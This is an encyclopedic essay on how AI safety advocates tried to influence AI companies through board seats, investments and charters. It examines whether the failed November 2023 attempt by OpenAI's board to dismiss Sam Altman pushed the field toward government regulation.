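# The shift in AI safety strategy from company board seats to government regulation after 2023

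## The OpenAI board dispute and the two ways of influencing AI companies

The shift in AI safety strategy after 2023 is a change, real or supposed, in how people who fear severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence try to influence the companies that build it. They can work inside a company, through its directors, investors and written commitments, or through the state, using laws, public testing bodies and legal duties to disclose. The inside approach failed publicly in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back. Two of the directors who lost their seats, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued that governments had to regulate AI because companies could not reliably govern themselves. It is not clear whether the rest of the AI safety field drew the same conclusion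 and acted on it, partly because governments had begun to act before the board dismissed Altman.

### The dismissal and the return

OpenAI's board had six members at the start of that November. Three worked for the company: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. D'Angelo and McCauley had joined in 2018 and Toner in 2021, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law-review article on AI startups (Fan and Nguyen, 2025).

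On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair of the board and resigned from the company the same day.

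The decision lasted less than a week. On 19 November the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, while *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) gives over 700 of 770. Late on 21 November, California time, the two sides reached what OpenAI described as an agreement in principle for Altman's return, which Fortune (2023) reported on the 22nd. OpenAI formally reinstated him on the 29th.

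D'Angelo was the only director who stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, took the third seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity* (Wade and Bach, 2023) pointed out that they were three of the four people who had voted for the dismissal. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman got no seats at first, though Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

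People still disagree about what the fight was over. Eleven days after the dismissal, Lostri and colleagues described the board as worried that Altman was not moving cautiously enough, though they conceded that details were sketchy. The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and saw no sign that worries about product safety or the pace of development had led to the decision. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

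The review calls for some caution because OpenAI released only a summary and the committee that oversaw it belonged to the board that replaced the directors who lost the dispute. However, sworn testimony is consistent with the review on the question of trust. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirms writing a memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". McCauley's deposition, which a jury heard in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, connects the two explanations. As The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported it, McCauley had joined a board built to resist pressure from investors, but the arrangement worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. Directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety either. Still, no one was asking the board to stop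 a particular dangerous model that November, so the record does not support treating the episode as a clean test of safety against profit.

### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Training large models turned out to cost billions of dollars, more than its founders expected to raise in donations, and in 2019 they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds.

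Control of the company was separate from investment in it. The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the company, so the nonprofit's board had final authority over everything the company did, including who ran it. Two rules protected this arrangement, known as nonprofit control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

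OpenAI also had a charter, a published statement of its purpose and commitments from 2018, and wrote it into its contracts. Its operating agreement, as quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, puts the duty to the mission and the charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Investors signed papers that opened with a large purple box warning them of this.

Venture capital firms ordinarily ask for board seats as a condition of investing in a startup, and with enough votes they can hire and fire its management. OpenAI's investors did not get seats. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and had no director on the board; Fan and Nguyen cite a report that it heard of Altman's dismissal a minute before the public did. Four people with no duty to maximise profit therefore had the formal power to dismiss the head of one of the most valuable startups in the world, and they used it.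 Employees and investors then got the decision reversed, although they had no votes on the board.

OpenAI replaced that structure in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation still under the nonprofit's control. Under US law, this is a for-profit company whose managers must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Delaware statute sets no weight for the public purpose, as Fan and Nguyen note, and leaves the balancing to the board.

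### Working from within and working through the state

Company governance means the rules and people that control a company from within. A board seat is the strongest form of it, because directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, though they do not manage the company themselves. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers, judges whether they serve the mission, and may properly dismiss a chief executive who does not. Directors therefore exert influence mostly through questions and advice, and only rarely through the much stronger power of dismissal.

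Investment can bring votes and sometimes the right to choose a director, but OpenAI was deliberately structured to give investors neither, so a safety-minded investor there would have had no more formal say than Microsoft. A charter gives directors and staff a text to appeal to, but its effect depends on who can enforce it.

Governments can bind companies whether or not their directors agree. Laws can forbid practices or require precautions, and penalize violations. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine advanced models for dangerous abilities, though sometimes only with the developer's agreement. Disclosure laws require companies to publish safety plans or to report test results and incidents. The main attraction of government action is that a statute can cover every frontier developer (a company that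 trains the most capable general-purpose models) in its jurisdiction, whereas a director at OpenAI can restrain only OpenAI. The drawback is that it depends on legislatures and elections. In the United States, state laws also risk pre-emption, in which a federal law or action overrides them.

Some proposals belong to both approaches. Fan and Nguyen want a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board, which would use government regulation to change company governance. Other scholars would have governments license private organizations to certify that AI developers meet safety goals set by the state; AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses several versions. A tally of the effort spent on each approach will exaggerate the contrast if it counts each of these proposals under only one.

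### The organizations and their funders

Safety organizations are nonprofits that mainly aim to reduce severe risks from advanced AI through research, advocacy or training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is one of the oldest. It long concentrated on alignment, the technical problem of making powerful AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute combine research or grants with public campaigning.

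Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It draws most of its funds from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is another large donor. Many people in these organizations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

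Safety organizations were connected to OpenAI's board through individual directors, and none held a seat in its own name. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was a director in 2019. Toner and McCauley both served on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Fan and Nguyen regard these links, and Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, as conflicts of interest that may have clouded the directors' judgment. They may be right, but the same links also made the seats a means of influence, since people who worried about AI risk gained a say by having some of their own on the board. The loss of two directors in 2023 was therefore a loss for a loose network, and one cannot simply look up which organization changed its strategy as a result.

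### Three claims and how to test them

The popular account makes three claims that can be true or false separately: that effort moved toward government after 2023, that the board's defeat caused the move, and that regulation replaced company governance rather than adding to it. Organizations could have turned to government for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, and people could have gone to lawmakers because of the defeat without giving up on boards.

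Dated records of strategy changes, policy hires and grants can mostly show whether effort moved. MIRI published a strategy update on 5 January 2024, seven weeks after the dismissal, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority, with some technical research continuing. But MIRI moved away from technical research and had no board seat to give up, so its change is evidence of more work on policy but doesn't show that less work went into company governance. Grant totals also need care, because a funder that doubles all its spending gives more to policy without shifting towards it. The claim of a shift would fail if policy's share of staff and money stayed flat, or if it had been climbing at the same rate before November 2023.

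The best evidence that the dispute caused the shift is testimony from someone in a position to know who names it as the reason. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee that "My experience on the board of OpenAI taught me how fragile internal guardrails are" and called action by policymakers imperative. Toner and McCauley (2024) had made the same argument in May 2024, in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. These statements are strong evidence of what two people concluded, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. Toner had already worked on AI policy for years and had helped found a policy centre in 2019, two years before joining OpenAI's board. A defeated director also has an obvious reason to blame the structure more than the way the board used it.

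Governments were already working on AI regulation before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which counts against the claim that the dismissal caused the shift toward regulation. *The AI power paradox* lists two examples from the first half of 2023: the G7 countries opened talks on AI governance in May, and the European Parliament passed its draft of the EU's AI Act in June. Before the dismissal, the White House had also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies and issued an executive order, and Britain had held its AI Safety Summit earlier the same month. While Altman's fate was still undecided, Chatham House's commentary *The drama at OpenAI* (2023) already described regulating AI as a government priority "from Washington to Delhi".

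MIRI's stated reasons for turning to policy also count against the board dispute as the cause, although the timing alone would strongly suggest a link. MIRI (2024) credited developments such as the release of ChatGPT with widening the range of views that policymakers would take seriously. It also cited growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hope for international agreements to halt frontier development. None of these reasons concerns who sat on OpenAI's board.

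The defeat at OpenAI may still have sped up a shift toward government regulation that was already under way, or given its advocates a better argument. One way to test this is to compare groups that had relied on OpenAI's board with groups that never had. If both turned to government at about the same pace, the defeat probably had little effect.

The claim that regulation replaced board seats is the hardest to support, because it requires evidence that safety advocates did less through boards as well as more through government. Such evidence would include funders no longer seeking board seats or stakes, safety-minded directors leaving without similar successors, and advocates dropping their demands on company boards once laws were passed. Continued efforts to influence companies through boards and trusts would count against the claim, and there have been some. Anthropic, which sold shares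 to the public in November 2026, has a trust that can choose four of its seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which Toner and McCauley had left almost three years earlier.

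## How board seats, investments and charters were meant to make AI companies safer

Before the dispute at OpenAI, people who hoped to make AI companies safer from within relied on board seats. Someone worried about AI risk would join a company's board, in return for money or because the founders trusted them. They would then learn what the company was building and how fast, so they could argue for safer decisions while there was still time to change them. If argument failed, they could vote with other directors to stop a project or dismiss the chief executive. Investments and charters were variations on the same idea.

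### What each step assumes

To get a board seat, a funder must have something the company wants. This is most likely while the company is young and short of money or reputation, so the funder has to guess years ahead which companies will matter. The funder also has to believe that the benefit of influencing the company outweighs the harm of helping it grow.

In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* (2022), Karnofsky complained that directors often know almost nothing about the organizations they control. Most have other jobs and meet only every few months, and the chief executive and staff set much of the agenda. Karnofsky wrote this the year after he left OpenAI's board, but he had served on many boards and said he was not describing any particular organization. His remedies included regular reviews of the chief executive, meetings without employees present, and a designated director whom staff could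 talk to in confidence. He admitted that staff often hold back even when a director promises them anonymity.

Directors also have to get people to act on what they learn. Karnofsky recommended a traffic-light rule from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. On green, the chief executive makes the decisions and the directors only advise. On yellow, the directors have doubts about the chief executive and should set a time limit for resolving them. On red, they look for a replacement. The light is usually green, so a director who wants a slower launch or a bigger safety team can usually only ask. Karnofsky listed exceptions where directors should not defer, including decisions that would weaken the board and risks that no later chief executive could undo. A dangerous AI model might count as such a risk, although his examples were mostly about money and management, such as a sharply higher chance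 of bankruptcy.

A majority of directors can do almost anything to a nonprofit: dismiss its chief executive, remove one another, or close it down. A single director therefore needs allies, and all of them must be willing to start a conflict after years of quiet agreement. Karnofsky thought the most important test of a director was whether they would replace the chief executive when, and only when, that served the mission. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could remove its directors, which protects safety-minded directors from investors but also means that no outsider can correct their mistakes. A board's vote also has little effect unless staff and investors accept the result, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff and investors did not accept the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive.

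### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit laboratory, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger deal in response.

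Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to one of the few companies that employed top researchers, were advancing the field, and were openly trying to build transformative AI, its term for AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, seemed to fit best. Open Philanthropy expected that such companies could give safety researchers a place to work, make their research more respectable, and influence policy if transformative AI looked close.

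Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was much larger than its other grants in AI safety. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also thought that planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, so it preferred a relationship that would let it react to events rather than a bet on any single line of research.

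Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, far more than the few hours a year he later described as typical for directors, so he did take seriously the problem of directors knowing too little about their company. He expected to push for alignment research, close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. None of the grant's stated aims required OpenAI to hold back a model or slow down, so they didn't test whether a board seat could get a company to do either.

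Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, added Christiano to its board.) These ties probably made the partnership easier to arrange. They also make Open Philanthropy's judgment harder to rely on, because it said it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI.

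### What came of the seat

Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership informally every year and in more depth after three years. It wanted to know whether the partnership had concretely affected what OpenAI did or changed Open Philanthropy's thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the leading groups, and whether the two organizations' leaders still agreed about risk. When deciding whether to renew the grant, it would consider whether OpenAI was a significant force for good, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one.

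The funder was clearly right that OpenAI would be important, but agreement about risk held up less well. Amodei, one of the funder's advisers, apparently decided that working inside OpenAI was not enough. He left during the pandemic and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the founders acted partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety.

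It is much harder to say whether Karnofsky's board seat changed anything OpenAI did. There seems to be no public example of a decision that went differently because he was a director. There may have been some, since boards usually work in confidence and a director who talks a chief executive out of something has good reason to keep quiet about it. But a funder that wanted to try the same approach at another company would have little evidence to go on.

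In 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI created its capped-profit company. In his essay, Karnofsky warned directors to watch for any move that shifts an organization's main activities beyond the board's control. OpenAI formally passed that test because the nonprofit kept final authority over the company. But the change also gave employees and investors a financial stake in how the board used its authority, which a formal test of control would not reveal.

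Karnofsky stepped down in 2021. By then his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, so he was helping to oversee a direct competitor of her company. Helen Toner, whom he had managed at Open Philanthropy, succeeded him, according to *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a December 2023 Wall Street Journal interview republished by Kanebridge News. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September, citing her expertise in AI policy and her work advising policymakers and grantmakers while at Open Philanthropy. Sam Altman praised her "emphasis on safety".

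The three years of funding had run out by then, and Open Philanthropy's description of the grant mentions no right to name a successor. Karnofsky later spoke of a seat "for Open Philanthropy for a few years", but the funder had no obvious legal claim to it by 2021. While money had helped secure the seat in 2017, Toner's appointment seems to have depended more on trust, which OpenAI's leaders were free to withdraw.

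### Hoffman's objection and Karnofsky's defence

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI must have wanted something besides money when it gave Open Philanthropy a board seat for $30 million, most obviously an endorsement. The grant was only 3 percent of the roughly $1 billion pledged to OpenAI. Some people concluded that Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, but Hoffman thought it showed that OpenAI hardly needed the money. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and people who looked to Open Philanthropy for advice on where to give or work would take that as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety.

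In the comments, readers questioned why OpenAI would need a charitable funder's approval when it already had famous founders and plenty of applicants. One commenter suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free because it valued his advice, and had charged for it only to make it easier to refuse other organizations. Another pointed out that pledges are not cash, so $30 million might have been a large part of what OpenAI could actually spend.

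Hoffman replied that the point about cash made things worse, because if the money did help OpenAI grow, Open Philanthropy was speeding up a company whose work he believed increased the danger. If the grant made no real financial difference, then what OpenAI got in return for the board seat was a better reputation. In both cases, the seat had a downside beyond the money spent on it.

The argument about reputation is an inference, and Hoffman had little evidence that the grant had changed anyone's mind. One commenter could not think of anybody who trusted OpenAI more because of it. Hoffman replied that he was worried about people who would arrive a year later, see the same funder supporting both OpenAI and its potential critics, hear no complaints, and assume that everyone agreed. He has some support from Open Philanthropy's announcement, which described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned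 with us" and was reviewed by OpenAI's staff before publication. But Open Philanthropy also expected the partnership to give safety research legitimacy, so each side may have been benefiting from the other's reputation.

A board seat can also make it much riskier for an academic to publish criticism of the company. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on the pace of product releases. Altman told her that she had harmed the company, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that he then tried to persuade other directors to remove her.

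Karnofsky defended the grant in January 2023, ten months before the dismissal, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He also treated the value of the grant as a separate question from whether OpenAI was good for the world, since much of the grant's purpose was "getting to be part of their early decision making".

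This is a reasonable reply to people who treat the grant as a simple donation, but a weaker one to Hoffman, who knew that the purpose was influence and doubted that it was worth the price. Karnofsky was judging his own work, he gave no examples of decisions he had improved, and his comparison with a hypothetical replacement for OpenAI cannot be checked.

Karnofsky kept trying to influence companies from within. By October 2025 he was working at Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he disclosed that he was married to its president. He drew an analogy with farm animal welfare, where campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy had persuaded grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. He said regulation could have achieved more, but companies were far easier to influence than governments. He cautioned that AI might turn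 out differently, and said the egg campaigns worked because the changes were cheap. Cheap precautions may spread from one AI company to another, but the directors' vote was meant for stopping valuable projects, which is expensive.

### Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn tried to make AI companies safer by investing in them. After making a fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009, he put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including AI companies he considered dangerous. He wanted to displace money "that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He was an early backer and a director of DeepMind. He offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met Amodei regularly there, but put no money into the company. When Amodei left, Tallinn got in touch at once and later led Anthropic's first large funding round, which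 raised $124 million.

A careful investor can displace less careful ones only if the company will raise a fixed amount. Suppose a startup wants $100 million. A careful investor who supplies $40 million leaves room for only $60 million from people who care less about safety, and the startup grows no faster than it would have otherwise. If the startup instead takes everyone's money and raises $140 million, the careful investor has displaced nobody and has paid for faster development. Hoffman's dilemma about the OpenAI grant applies here too. Tallinn, who saw the problem, was glad that a company focused on safety would exist, but he also called its creation "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up the race.

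Even where displacement works, it may not last. By April 2023 Anthropic had taken $300 million from Google, more than twice the whole round that Tallinn had led. Early investors have the most influence when a company is choosing its structure and first directors, and much less once it needs sums that only the largest technology companies and public markets can supply.

Perhaps for that reason, Tallinn also cared about who sat on Anthropic's board. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, instead of taking a seat himself. He wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Directors owe their duties to the company, so an investor cannot simply give them orders. Tallinn was relying on Muehlhauser to keep worrying about the same things he did. He had already concluded that his strategy had failed by the time he spoke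 to Semafor, almost seven months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of the race to build AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but the charter gives an example of a trigger: a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

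Two closely matched companies both have an incentive to skip tests. If one drops out and lends its staff and computers to the other, the leader can be careful without losing the race. But under the charter, OpenAI itself would first have to decide that the rival was ahead, close to AGI, and safe enough to deserve help. A company that believes in its own approach can honestly say no to any of these. The directors would also depend heavily on the chief executive's account of how the two companies compared.

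Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, was an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help under the clause from 2021 onward. OpenAI had not invoked the clause by November 2023. It had not necessarily broken its promise, because nobody had shown that Anthropic was within two years of AGI. Part of the problem with the clause is that violations are very hard to detect.

The charter contained a principle that directors could use, that OpenAI's success mattered less than a good outcome for humanity. Toner applied it when a lawyer for OpenAI warned that dismissing Altman could destroy the company, replying that this "would actually be consistent with the mission". According to Kanebridge News, she later said that she had been responding to an attempt at intimidation, and that the directors had worked hard to keep the company going. Her remark startled some of the executives in the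 negotiations, even though the charter had, five years earlier, committed OpenAI to stop competing under some conditions.

### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind's founders tried to secure independent oversight by contract. In the year before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google's summary of an article in the magazine *1843*. The agreement was supposed to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The board's membership was secret, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

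On paper, the ethics board was a stronger safeguard than a board seat or a charter, because it was a separate body with control over the technology itself. But its special power applied to AGI, so it would do little about the many less capable systems that came first, and somebody would have to decide when a system counted as AGI.

DeepMind's managers later sought more independence for the whole laboratory, with proposals that included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Such a board is not meaningfully independent, and it is unclear what this change meant for the earlier agreement.

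The sale of DeepMind to Google weakened the founders' bargaining position, which explains much of the result. Before the sale, they could refuse to sell unless Google accepted their terms. Afterwards, Google owned the company, and DeepMind's managers could ask for independence but had no vote on whether they got it. Tallinn's early investment and board role also gave him no say over DeepMind once Google had bought it.

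Employees have had even less leverage. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a researcher describes sending a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, before Google agreed a contract with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who let it stall. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. By the researcher's account, Google then signed a contract with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the researcher resigned.

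## Why the OpenAI board could not make its decision hold

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then agreed to his return because the company could not run without its staff and Microsoft's computers, neither of which the directors controlled. He could return only if the board agreed. No court or regulator stepped in, and OpenAI's investors had no votes to remove the directors. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that all four directors who dismissed Altman had signed the termination.

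### Staff who could leave together

An engineer who resigns alone in protest loses a salary and is replaced. Hundreds who leave together can take most of a company's knowledge with them, but each has to believe that the others will go too. The staff letter of 20 November made this easier to believe. Mira Murati, whom the board had just replaced as interim chief executive, signed first, and the signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all staff. Fan and Nguyen note that the signatories also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, who later became chair, and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

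The directors had not expected employees to revolt. Ilya Sutskever had worked at OpenAI since its founding, yet in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he says he did not expect them "to feel strongly either way". According to OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board had thought dismissing Sam Altman would ease management problems. Sutskever then changed sides. He told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had feared the turmoil would destroy the company, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported.

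Employees had money at stake as well. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion, according to press reports at the time. The sale would fail if OpenAI collapsed, so staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his honesty.

It is hard to tell how much the sale mattered. The passages of the letter that Fan and Nguyen quote are about the directors' competence and their handling of the dismissal. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own shares, although his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. By May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Most employees could believe that they were protecting both the mission and their savings, so their signatures do not show which they cared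 about more.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had prepared a new subsidiary within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft thought hiring Altman and his team might cost nearly $25 billion. Nadella wanted to stop them from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

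Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, while one of Musk's lawyers said Nadella had been instrumental in it. Either way, Microsoft's offer put pressure on the board, because holding out risked sending most of the research team there, where they would carry on the same work and no nonprofit could stop them. Without the offer, the directors could have waited for tempers to cool or accepted a smaller and slower OpenAI. Lostri and colleagues pointed out that Altman would have had fewer checks on him at Microsoft than at OpenAI. So even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have voted to take him back.

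Microsoft might not have wanted to go through with its offer. It would have been costly, and Microsoft had already diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI, which Nadella described as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. But the directors could not find out whether the offer was serious without risking the company.

### Dependence on Microsoft's computers and money

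Microsoft had influence over OpenAI even though it had no director on the board. It invested in OpenAI and built supercomputers for it. In return it got a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 Microsoft employees inside the company, and a say in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology.

During the crisis Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reported that he explained the phrase to the jury: Microsoft supplied the computing underneath OpenAI's models, built products such as Copilot on top of them, and offered programmers access to them. He had meant to reassure customers that these services would survive if OpenAI did not. This was bad news for the directors, because Microsoft could continue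 with OpenAI's technology and staff but without OpenAI's board.

OpenAI had no comparable way to continue without Microsoft or another investor as rich. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever told the court. The directors would have understood this without Microsoft threatening to switch anything off.

Over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that Helen Toner was its strongest supporter on the board. Toner testified that it was worth considering among a set of difficult options. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify. A merger would probably have made the staff revolt worse, since it would have put employees under a competitor whose founders had left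 OpenAI.

### An explanation that persuaded few people

The board needed to convince employees and Microsoft that it had a good reason for dismissing Altman. Its announcement accused him of a lack of candour without giving an example. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and called the affair "amateur city". On the Sunday, the board added that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but this explanation was still very general.

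The directors had more evidence than they published. Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo, supported by screenshots that came mostly from Murati. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the board's discussions. But Sutskever had not spoken to several people the memo named as witnesses. He admitted in his deposition that some of what he thought he knew was second-hand, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati as its main source and invited everyone else in it to dispute its claims.

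Murati could have vouched for the decision, but the directors had not secured her public support before they acted. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate before she would stay on as interim chief executive, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati, however, said that her complaints were entirely about management, that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board's process could not be trusted (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

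Murati was right about the process. Toner accepted under questioning that the board had not heard Altman's or Greg Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or any warning to the people most affected. Some secrecy was hard to avoid if the directors were right about how Altman would react, but it meant that hardly anyone outside the board knew enough to defend them when he fought back.

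### What Altman had told the directors

Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. Fortune (2024) reported that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman had also not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Toner added that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes.

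Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the dispute, replied in *The Economist* that month. They rejected the former directors' claims and cited WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not led to Altman's dismissal. They said that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" during six months of almost daily contact with the company. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, pointed out that hardly any of this contradicted Toner. She had accused Altman of misleading the board, and the new directors answered mainly that safety was not the reason for firing him. His behaviour towards them in 2024 is also weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors, because by then a board had already shown that it was willing to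 dismiss him.

The failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch is Toner's most famous example, but not her strongest. Mowshowitz, who largely took her side, thought it was a fairly small mistake in isolation, because nobody expected the launch to matter so much. But Toner was complaining about a pattern. She told the jury that learning about ChatGPT from screenshots did not surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed and had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the lack of notice. Musk's lawyers called Zilis as a witness and also represented her, so her testimony is weaker evidence than a neutral witness's would be.

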